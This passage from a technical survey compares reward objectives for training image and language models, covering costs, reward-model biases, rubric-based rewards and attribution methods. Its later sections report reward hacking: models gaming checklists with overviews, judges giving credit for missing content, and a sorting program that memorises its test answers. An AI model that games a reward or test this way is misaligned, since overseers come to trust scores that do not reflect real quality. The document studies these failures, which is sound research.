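When an original picture exists, designed losses can limit what a learned reward changes. *DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to restoring damaged photographs of faces. Its reward model scores the restored face, and LPIPS compares it with the original. Another loss compares only the coarse parts of the two pictures, so the reward has more influence over fine details such as skin and hair. A fourth term limits changes to the generator's parameters.

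They also update the reward model at regular intervals during training, using pairs that each contain an original photograph and the generator's latest restoration. The original always counts as the better image, so nobody has to label the pairs.

The table shows what each part added to DiffBIR, an existing restoration system. Landmark error measures how far features such as the eyes and mouth are from their correct positions. MUSIQ is an automatic rating of image quality.

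| Training | Landmark error (lower is better) | MUSIQ | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2.27 | 74.46 | 5.79 |
| Designed losses and parameter limit | 1.96 | 54.70 | 5.66 |
| With a fixed reward model added | 1.88 | 71.12 | 5.61 |
| With an updated reward model | 1.86 | 74.82 | 5.85 |

The designed losses kept the features in place but made the faces too smooth. A fixed reward model restored detail but also produced acne-like marks, even with the designed losses still active. Updating the reward model removed the marks. The evidence for better faces is limited to example pictures and automatic scores, because people judged pairs of faces only to train and test the reward model.

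Each update trains the reward model to distinguish real photographs from the generator's current output, as a discriminator does, so the most effective version of this learned reward was partly an adversarial loss. It requires an original image that should be preferred in every comparison. Face restoration provides one, but there is no such original when a user requests an image of, for example, a fox reading a newspaper.

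## What each route costs in human labels, samples and computing

Researchers often call a training method "sample-efficient", which can leave unclear what it saves. Training requires human judgments of outputs, generated outputs for the model to learn from, computing time and memory to turn those outputs into updates, and engineers' work to choose the objective and get the training to work. Backpropagation through a reward model may need fewer generated images than reinforcement learning (RL), but it needs just as many human judgments if both use the same reward model.

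### Human judgments

| Measure | Human judgments | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 484,000 | Mostly which of two distorted patches was closer to the original |
| ImageReward | 136,892 | Which of two generated images was better |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 | Choices covering 433,760 pairs of images |
| Stiennon and colleagues' reward model | 64,832 | Which of two summaries was better |

The HPSv2 figures come from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlignProp. Language reward models can need as many comparisons, and one that Ono and colleagues trained in 2026 used more than a million.

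In an experiment from *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026), one researcher compared 3,200 pairs of images in about four hours, or 4.5 seconds per pair. At that pace, the human choices behind HPSv2 would take roughly 1,000 hours and those behind LPIPS roughly 600.

Disagreement between annotators increases the number of judgments needed. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 59.7% on the HPSv2 data. If every pair has a better image and each annotator independently picks it with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 59.7% when $p$ is 0.72. One annotator would then be wrong 28% of the time, a majority of three 19% and a majority of five 14%, so halving the error rate would take five times as many judgments.

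LPIPS and HPSv2 are public, so a team can train on either without collecting its own human judgments. Researchers still use LPIPS in 2026, although the judgments behind it date from 2018. It compares an output with an original, and that task changes little as generators improve.

Preference models become outdated faster than hand-designed objectives. Shen and colleagues say that many were trained on images from outdated generators and often need adjusting before they can be used to train a newer one. There is no standard interval for updating them. Christiano and colleagues collected new human comparisons throughout training, and Stiennon and colleagues collected them between training rounds.

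McAllister and colleagues trained an image generator directly on 3,200 human comparisons, with no reward model and no earlier preference data. One researcher judged new images in each of 50 rounds. This took far fewer judgments than HPSv2, but they reflected one person's taste, and the only published results are example images. Another run would need new judgments because there is no reward model to score the next generator's images.

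### Generated samples in the 2023 tests

The best-known evidence that backpropagation needs fewer samples comes from two comparisons with DDPO, the early RL method for image generators.

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score on a scale from 1 to 10, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. DRaFT, which uses the reward's gradient, maximized the score more than 200 times faster. Clark and colleagues got the DDPO figure from its developers because a bug had affected the published results.

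Prabhudesai and colleagues found AlignProp 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO. In their tests on four A100 graphics cards, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

The untrained generator averaged 2.74 on the training prompts and AlignProp eventually reached 3.30, so the target of 2.8 required only about a tenth of AlignProp's gain. The test shows that DDPO improved slowly at first, but not how long it would have taken to match AlignProp's final score.

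People preferred AlignProp's images for quality over DDPO's in 82.4% of comparisons and over the untrained generator's in 79.2%. DDPO had raised the HPSv2 score only to 2.87 after 100 epochs, so the DDPO comparison was in effect between a trained generator and a nearly untrained one.

### Computing and memory

Fewer images don't always mean less computing, because methods differ in how much work they do per image. By the usual convention, a backward pass through a network takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Suppose a generator takes 50 steps to make an image, and training then reruns $K$ of those steps with gradients. Ignoring the reward model, the cost in forward passes is

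$$50+3K$$

Training only the last step takes 53 passes, and training five steps takes 65. Backpropagating through all 50 steps takes 200, the same as RL when it trains every step once. Backpropagation therefore needs fewer passes per image only when it skips most of the steps. RL often trains on the same images several times, and each repeat adds another 150 passes.

Memory is a bigger problem for backpropagation than for RL. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one image takes about 20 GB, so storing the activations for 50 steps would take about 1 TB. LoRA halved this, and gradient checkpointing brought it down to 15 GB. RL can process one step at a time, so its memory use doesn't have to grow with the number of steps.

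Skipping steps saves memory and computation, but it can slow learning. After 100 epochs, AlignProp's HPSv2 score was 2.91 when it trained one step, 3.14 with ten steps and 3.30 with a random number between 0 and 50. Training all 50 steps every time gave the worst result, with the generator producing the same image for every prompt within two epochs.

### One reward, two optimizers

The 2023 tests suggest a large advantage for backpropagation, but RL did better in ReDiF, where Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained fast "student" generators to match slow "teachers". On ImageNet-64, a set of 64 × 64-pixel images, the teacher took 256 steps and the student took 8. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the teacher, Stable Diffusion 1.5, took 50 steps and the student took 5.

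The student began as a copy of the teacher, and both models generated an image from the same noise. The reward was the similarity of the two images, measured with one or more encoders, which are frozen networks that turn images into lists of numbers. One version used only CLIP, which was trained on images and captions. The other averaged the similarity scores from four networks, including CLIP and LPIPS.

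The researchers trained some students by RL and others by backpropagation, with the same rewards, starting model and number of epochs. They measured the results by FID, a distance between the distributions of generated and real images (lower is better). The table shows the mean FID, its standard deviation across random seeds, and the computing time on one A100.

| Dataset and reward | FID with RL | FID with backpropagation | GPU hours, RL | GPU hours, backpropagation |
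|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP | 18.84 ± 2.01 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 3.67 | 3.36 |
| ImageNet-64, four networks | 18.60 ± 1.63 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 3.84 | 3.94 |
| COCO, CLIP | 27.42 ± 0.84 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| COCO, four networks | 26.36 ± 0.78 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Before training, the student's FID was 35.04 on ImageNet-64 and 31.45 on COCO. RL had a lower average FID than backpropagation in all four comparisons. The COCO results are stronger evidence because the gaps are several times the variation between seeds. With the CLIP reward, backpropagation didn't improve the COCO student.

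The two optimizers differed in other ways. Backpropagation trained only the last few steps, while RL trained all of them. Only RL added random noise at each step. On ImageNet-64, RL's learning rate was three times backpropagation's. RL also went over each batch of images four times.

The reward measured similarity to the teacher's image rather than human preference, and nobody rated the pictures. A lower FID doesn't guarantee that people will prefer individual images, because FID compares whole collections and depends partly on their variety.

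Tighkhorshid and colleagues chose how long to train by monitoring FID on separate images. When they trained a COCO student by RL for 50 epochs instead of 20, it developed visible artifacts by epoch 35, so RL's lead might have been smaller in a longer test.

### Why the results differ

The number of steps is a likely reason for the reversal. RL judges all the random choices that produced an image by a single score, and the 2023 generators made those choices over about 50 steps, while ReDiF's students took 8 or 5. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues tried 16 steps with the same training budget, RL did worse on every measure and varied more between seeds. Better RL algorithms can't explain the reversal, because ReDiF took its RL settings from DDPO, the method that lost badly in 2023.

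The tests also measured different things. The 2023 comparisons looked at how quickly each method raised the reward, while ReDiF compared image quality after a fixed amount of training. A method can raise the reward quickly without improving FID.

Wang and colleagues call backpropagation sample-efficient in their FlowBP paper, but they compared their methods only with other kinds of backpropagation. Their larger models trained for 300 updates of 64 images each, or about 19,200 images. That is a modest number, but without an RL run on the same task, it doesn't show that backpropagation needs fewer samples than RL.

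### Later head-to-head tests

Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the image generator FLUX. They trained LeapAlign and other backpropagation methods, including ReFL, for as many iterations as two RL methods, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO. On HPSv3, which none of them had trained on, FLUX scored 13.50 before training, 14.75 with MixGRPO, 14.83 with DanceGRPO, 15.51 with ReFL and 15.77 with LeapAlign. However, an iteration can take different amounts of computing in different methods, MixGRPO had trained on three rewards instead of one, and the scores are automatic rather than human ratings.

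In Shen and colleagues' test on FLUX, the methods differed far more in computing time than in reward. DanceGRPO took 480 GPU hours to reach about the same HPSv2.1 score that ReFL reached in 16 and DRaFT-LV in 24. SRPO took 5.3 hours, and they describe it as more than 75 times as efficient as DanceGRPO, but SRPO also changed the reward. With the ordinary reward, its training procedure took 16 hours, a thirtieth of DanceGRPO's time. That reward slightly lowered people's overall ratings of the pictures whichever method used it, so backpropagation raised the score with much less computing but did not improve the pictures.

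McAllister and colleagues tested whether RL needs the reward's gradient to be efficient. Their method makes two slightly different images from the same starting noise, then trains every denoising step to move toward the better one. If $\Delta x$ is the difference between the images and $\Delta R$ the difference between their rewards, the direction of the update is

$$\frac{\Delta R\,\Delta x}{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}$$

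In the one-number example with reward $-(x-3)^2$, outputs of 0.9 and 1.1 score −4.41 and −3.61. The formula gives $0.8\times0.2/0.04=4$, which is exactly the slope at $x=1$. Real images have many pixels, though, and a pair of images gives the slope only along the direction in which the two differ.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of PickScore and a vision-language model's judgment of whether the image matched the prompt. They then used a separate benchmark to measure how well the images followed prompts.

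| Training method | Score after 200 epochs | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
| Paired images | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| The reward's true gradient instead of the paired difference | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| The same gradient, also backpropagated through the denoising steps | 66.69 | 68.78 |

Replacing the estimate with the true gradient brought no benefit, and backpropagating through the denoising steps did worse than Flow-GRPO. In this experiment, RL was inefficient because it used scores in a noisy way, not because it lacked a gradient. The test didn't include LeapAlign or DRTune, which limit how much the gradient can grow during backpropagation.

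The paired method reached a chosen reward level 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO when both used 40 denoising steps, and 5 times faster than a version of Flow-GRPO that used 10. Other methods also reduce the computing that RL needs. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists AWM, a method that matched Flow-GRPO on three benchmarks with reported speedups of 8 to 24 times. *OP-GRPO* (2026) reports that reusing earlier images matched or slightly beat Flow-GRPO in 1,150 training steps instead of 1,600.

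These gains are about as large as the gap Prabhudesai and colleagues measured in 2023. They don't show that RL has caught up with backpropagation, because backpropagation has improved too, and these RL studies compared their methods with Flow-GRPO, not LeapAlign or FlowBP.

### Engineers' time

Researchers rarely report how long it took to design an objective, but the number of trial runs gives some idea. Tighkhorshid and colleagues tried 14 rewards on each dataset. On ImageNet-64, the final FID ranged from 18.60 with the four-network reward to 33.11 with the DINOv3 encoder alone, which was hardly better than no training. On COCO, DINOv3 did as well as CLIP, so results on one dataset didn't show which reward to use on the other. At about 3.7 GPU hours per run, trying each reward once on ImageNet-64 takes about 52 GPU hours.

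A learned reward replaces some of this work with collecting human judgments, but engineers still have to check for reward hacking and adjust the reward. RL makes the adjustments easier. For example, Tighkhorshid and colleagues added a term for JPEG file size to the reward without changing the rest of the training procedure.

| Route | Human judgments | Generated samples | Computing and memory | Engineers' time |
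|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed differentiable loss | None for a new task; LPIPS reuses judgments from 2018 | One output per training example at each update | Usually one forward and one backward pass | Choosing and weighting the terms; obtaining reference images |
| Backpropagation through a reward model | Often 100,000 or more for a new image reward model, or none with a public one; renewal as generators change | About 19,200 images in FlowBP's larger runs | 16 to 24 GPU hours in Shen and colleagues' test; memory grows with the steps trained, unless recomputed | Choosing which steps to train; finding a differentiable reward |
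| RL on a reward model | The same as for backpropagation | 50,000 images for DDPO on animal prompts; fewer with newer methods | 480 GPU hours in the same test; memory for one step at a time | Tuning the RL; changing the reward is easy |
| RL on live human choices | 3,200 in one experiment, and new ones for each run | Two images per choice | No reward model to train or run | Keeping a person available throughout training |

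## What people can inspect and correct in each kind of objective

Engineers can adjust an objective more quickly if they can see what is wrong with it. People usually call this transparency, which covers three abilities: reading what the objective rewards, predicting what a model trained on it will produce, and fixing one fault without disturbing the rest. An objective can allow one of these without the others.

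SSIM, for example, is easy to read. Its brightness term compares the average brightness of two patches with the formula $r$. Without the small constant, an output of 0.2 scores 0.80 if the original is 0.1, while an output of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the original is 0.8. Anyone with the formula can see that the same error lowers the score more in dark areas.

The effect on training is harder to foresee. Suppose the original patch has a brightness of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and the network can't tell which from the input. The best guess under squared error is 0.5. The best guess under SSIM's brightness term is the geometric mean, 0.4, so this term pushes the network to darken patches whose brightness it can't determine. If the two possibilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the geometric mean is no longer best, and guesses of about 0.14 and 0.66 tie instead. SSIM's other terms also affect the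 final picture, so the combined effect is even harder to predict.

Once engineers know about such a fault, they can add a term or change a weight. But the terms can interfere with one another, as they did in Jo and colleagues' face restorer.

Designed losses that contain trained networks are much harder to interpret. Anyone can print the 1,472 fitted weights in LPIPS, but the weights don't show what each VGG channel responds to. A discriminator is even harder, because it changes throughout training. Engineers can still correct some faults by removing bad training examples, because the generator learns to match the examples in the training set.

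Reward models are deep networks too. When training backpropagates through one, engineers can at least display the gradient to see which parts of a picture would change the score if altered. With reinforcement learning (RL), the scoring model may run on another company's servers, so engineers see only its outputs.

### Whose judgments a reward model holds

A reward model also doesn't show disagreement among the people whose judgments trained it. Suppose people choose a brief answer over a detailed one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model scores the brief answer 0.41 higher, whether every person picks it 60% of the time or 60% of people always pick it and the other 40% always pick the detailed one.

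*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) examined the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Annotators agreed 72% of the time overall. Among the researchers, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest kind of comparison to about 80% on the easiest, and it rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs. The 22 votes on one pair of summaries split evenly, while the votes on another pair were unanimous.

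Gooding and Mansoor then trained reward models on sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The table shows the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of news summaries.

| Comparisons used for training | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
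| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement best predicted people's choices on new pairs, but its scores tracked factual consistency less than half as well as those of the model trained on the clearest cases. Measuring only its accuracy would not have revealed this weakness.

Reward models can also exaggerate slight tendencies in their data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments with those of four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges. A language model rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, and three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per trait.

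Across all the traits, the models' choices differed from the majority human choice 39.4% of the time. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. Yet in a sample of their training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon only 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. The commercial judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

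The preferences also vary between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in a large Anthropic dataset used for many reward models, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters compared with 940. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three collections of human votes. Politeness was relevant to 42% of the comparisons from public chatbot arenas, but voters there didn't appear to favor polite answers as people in the other two collections did. A team that trains on one collection therefore adopts its voters' preferences about politeness, perhaps without knowing it.

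### Repairing a reward model

Engineers have tried for years to remove reward models' bias toward longer answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, lengthening the correct answer without changing its result. An older model favored the longer version. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, penalized it and so more often preferred a shorter wrong answer. All five were also biased against expressions of doubt, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure".

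Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, $h$, before computing the score. They averaged these lists over long answers and over short ones, took the difference as the direction $p$, scaled to length 1, and removed that direction from every answer:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

If $p=(1,0)$, an answer with $h=(3,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$. This removes the length information in the first number from the score, along with any useful detail that number also records. The method reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and the order of answers without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test, but biases toward flattery and particular models' writing styles persisted.

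A repair that works on a test set can still fail in training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with RL, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A multiple-choice test showed no change.

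Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair of a biased reward from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because the result also depends on the model being trained. To check a repair, engineers have to optimize a model against the repaired reward and measure other traits of its outputs. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none came with enough information to establish success.

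It can even be unclear what a successful repair would be. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favor detailed answers, which tend to be longer, so a reward with no relation to length may also be wrong.

### Written criteria

Another approach is to write the objective in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 Anthropic method that uses the same written principles for every task. Rubrics are more specific because each prompt has its own list of criteria.

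Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and write 7 to 20 criteria. For a patient with severe acidosis, one criterion required the answer to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

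$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With one criterion of each of the first three kinds, an answer that misses only the optional one scores 1.7/2.0 = 0.85. An engineer could then add "avoids misinformation" as a pitfall criterion. The same answer would score 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 if it met the new criterion and 1.7/2.9 = 0.59 if it didn't, and anyone could trace the change to that criterion and its weight.

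Training Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics improved its HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A further experiment using HealthBench's own questions for training helps separate the benefit of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| HealthBench score after training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
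|---|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The reference answer helped almost as much as the rubric, and using both worked best. Human-written rubrics reached 34.8%, about the same as the best machine-written ones.

The most effective version showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall score. It was not the most readable version, because a single score hides how much each criterion counted. A fixed list of general criteria, the version closest to a set of written principles, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

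Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a prompted judge, not a reward model trained on preferences. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They used each source of scores to choose the better of two answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the choices with DPO. InFoBench measures the share of a prompt's requirements that an answer meets. The IFEval column shows how often an answer passed every automatic check under strict rules.

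| Source of the choices | InFoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Judge's overall score | 76.1 | 68.9 |
| Judge's scores for four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 69.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 68.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.2 |
| Checklist for each prompt | 84.1 | 72.6 |

Checklists were the only source that improved the model on all five benchmarks in the study, though the gain in this IFEval column was negligible. Checklists have an advantage on these two benchmarks because both test explicit requirements. On AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests, the Skywork reward model did much better than checklists.

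### How models game a rubric

In Viswanathan and colleagues' first trials, models sometimes gamed the checklists by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer. To correct this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and without off-topic material. Correcting a reward model would have required new training data or a change to the network's internals.

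Mahmoud and colleagues tested how far this gaming can go by training models on medical and scientific rubrics and having three stronger language models check the results. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. In a typical error, the judge credited an answer with meeting a two-part criterion when it met only one part. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "Vacuous Credit," in which judges give high scores even when the required information or action is missing. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and testing, so some of its gains may come from the same errors.

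A stronger judge reduced the rejected share to between 15% and 21%, but a second problem remained. The three checkers preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

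The rubrics' weighting probably explains the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require verified correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Language models, not people, judged these answers, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

People can repair a rubric by adding negative criteria, but good ones are hard to write. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that language models have trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead checks a rubric for defects and repairs them before RL begins.

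### Scores for named attributes

A reward model can also score named qualities separately and combine them. Oprea and Bâra added four measurements to a text-based reward model: the answer's length, its toxicity, its relevance to the prompt and whether it refuses the request. The best model picked the preferred answer 72% of the time using the text alone. Adding toxicity alone raised this to 78%, relevance to 77%, length to 75% and refusal to 74%. Adding all four raised it to 83%.

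An engineer who finds that the model overrates long answers can look up the weight on length and lower it. But the score also includes a part from the text network and a part that depends on how the text and the measurements interact. The network can estimate length from the text, so lowering the visible weight may not remove the preference.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead looks for separate features inside a trained network. There are too many for people to interpret, so GPT-4o reads the passages that activate each feature and describes the feature. One feature, for example, responds to calculation and programming. People can read these descriptions, but they have to rely on GPT-4o to describe the reward model accurately.

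### Tracing a verdict to particular words

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to a score. Oprea and Bâra applied two of them, SHAP and LIME, to a pair of replies to someone who felt better when drunk. The preferred reply suggested deep breaths and mindfulness. SHAP gave "alcohol" by far the largest positive contribution in that reply, 0.72, while LIME ranked "calm" first. SHAP also gave "alcohol" a positive contribution in the rejected reply, which expressed happiness that the person was enjoying their drinking. The word's contribution depends on its context, so a list of influential words isn't a rule that a person could check or edit.

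Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use attribution for training. Their judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, which decides whether an answer meets a criterion. For each token $t$, they multiply its embedding $e_t$ by the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, $g_t$. They then divide the reward among the $T$ tokens according to the results:

$$b_t=g_t^\top e_t,\qquad r_t=r\,\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}e^{b_k/\tau}}$$

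With Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the HealthBench score to 51.1, compared with 47.8 for ordinary GRPO, and matched GRPO's results in a little over half as many training steps.

Better training doesn't show that the attributions explain the verdict. If three tokens have attributions of 2, 0 and −1, a softmax with temperature $\tau = 1$ gives them 84%, 11% and 4% of the reward, so the last token receives a positive share even though it counted against the verdict. The attributions also rely on a linear approximation, which may be poor for a deep network.

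*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) starts from written critiques instead. It matches each comment to the passage it describes and trains a reward model to score passages and write its own critiques. A person can then read a reason next to each score, but, as with Song and colleagues' reward model, the reason may not have determined the score.

### Rewards that a program can check

In programming and mathematics, engineers can often avoid using a judge. A unit test, for example, runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Gunjal and colleagues describe such rewards as rubrics with a single criterion. These rewards are designed objectives and among the easiest to read, but have no useful gradient.

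Checkable rewards can also cover parts of ordinary writing. Language models are unreliable at deciding whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, so Viswanathan and colleagues used short programs to check such requirements and averaged the result with the language model judge's score.

Even when a test is easy to read, the highest-scoring solution can be one that people didn't expect. Suppose the reward for a sorting program is the share of three test lists that it sorts correctly. A program that only stores the three answers gets the full reward. An engineer who notices this can add more lists or generate new ones for every attempt, and the old tests still measure the same thing. Engineers can't make a comparable repair for whether the code is pleasant to read, because no test measures that.

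### Readable but incomplete

People who prefer learned rewards argue that the real danger of a readable objective is false assurance. Engineers can check every item on the list and still miss something people care about that was left out. The medical rubrics support this argument, because training could make the answers worse even when each criterion was sensible and the judge was mostly accurate.

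Evidence also suggests that people can't fully state what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's stated priorities help to predict which AI responses they reward. Adding the priorities didn't improve the predictions, but adding the same people's feedback on specific responses in other conversations helped slightly. A reward model learns from choices, so it can pick up preferences that people haven't written down.

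A learned reward model can learn to favor jargon in the same way, and that bias is harder to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to suspect each of their five biases in advance and build pairs of answers to test for it. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance in their rubrics by sorting 12,956 criteria into types, but they had a reason to look only because the checkers had preferred the original model when they judged without the rubric.
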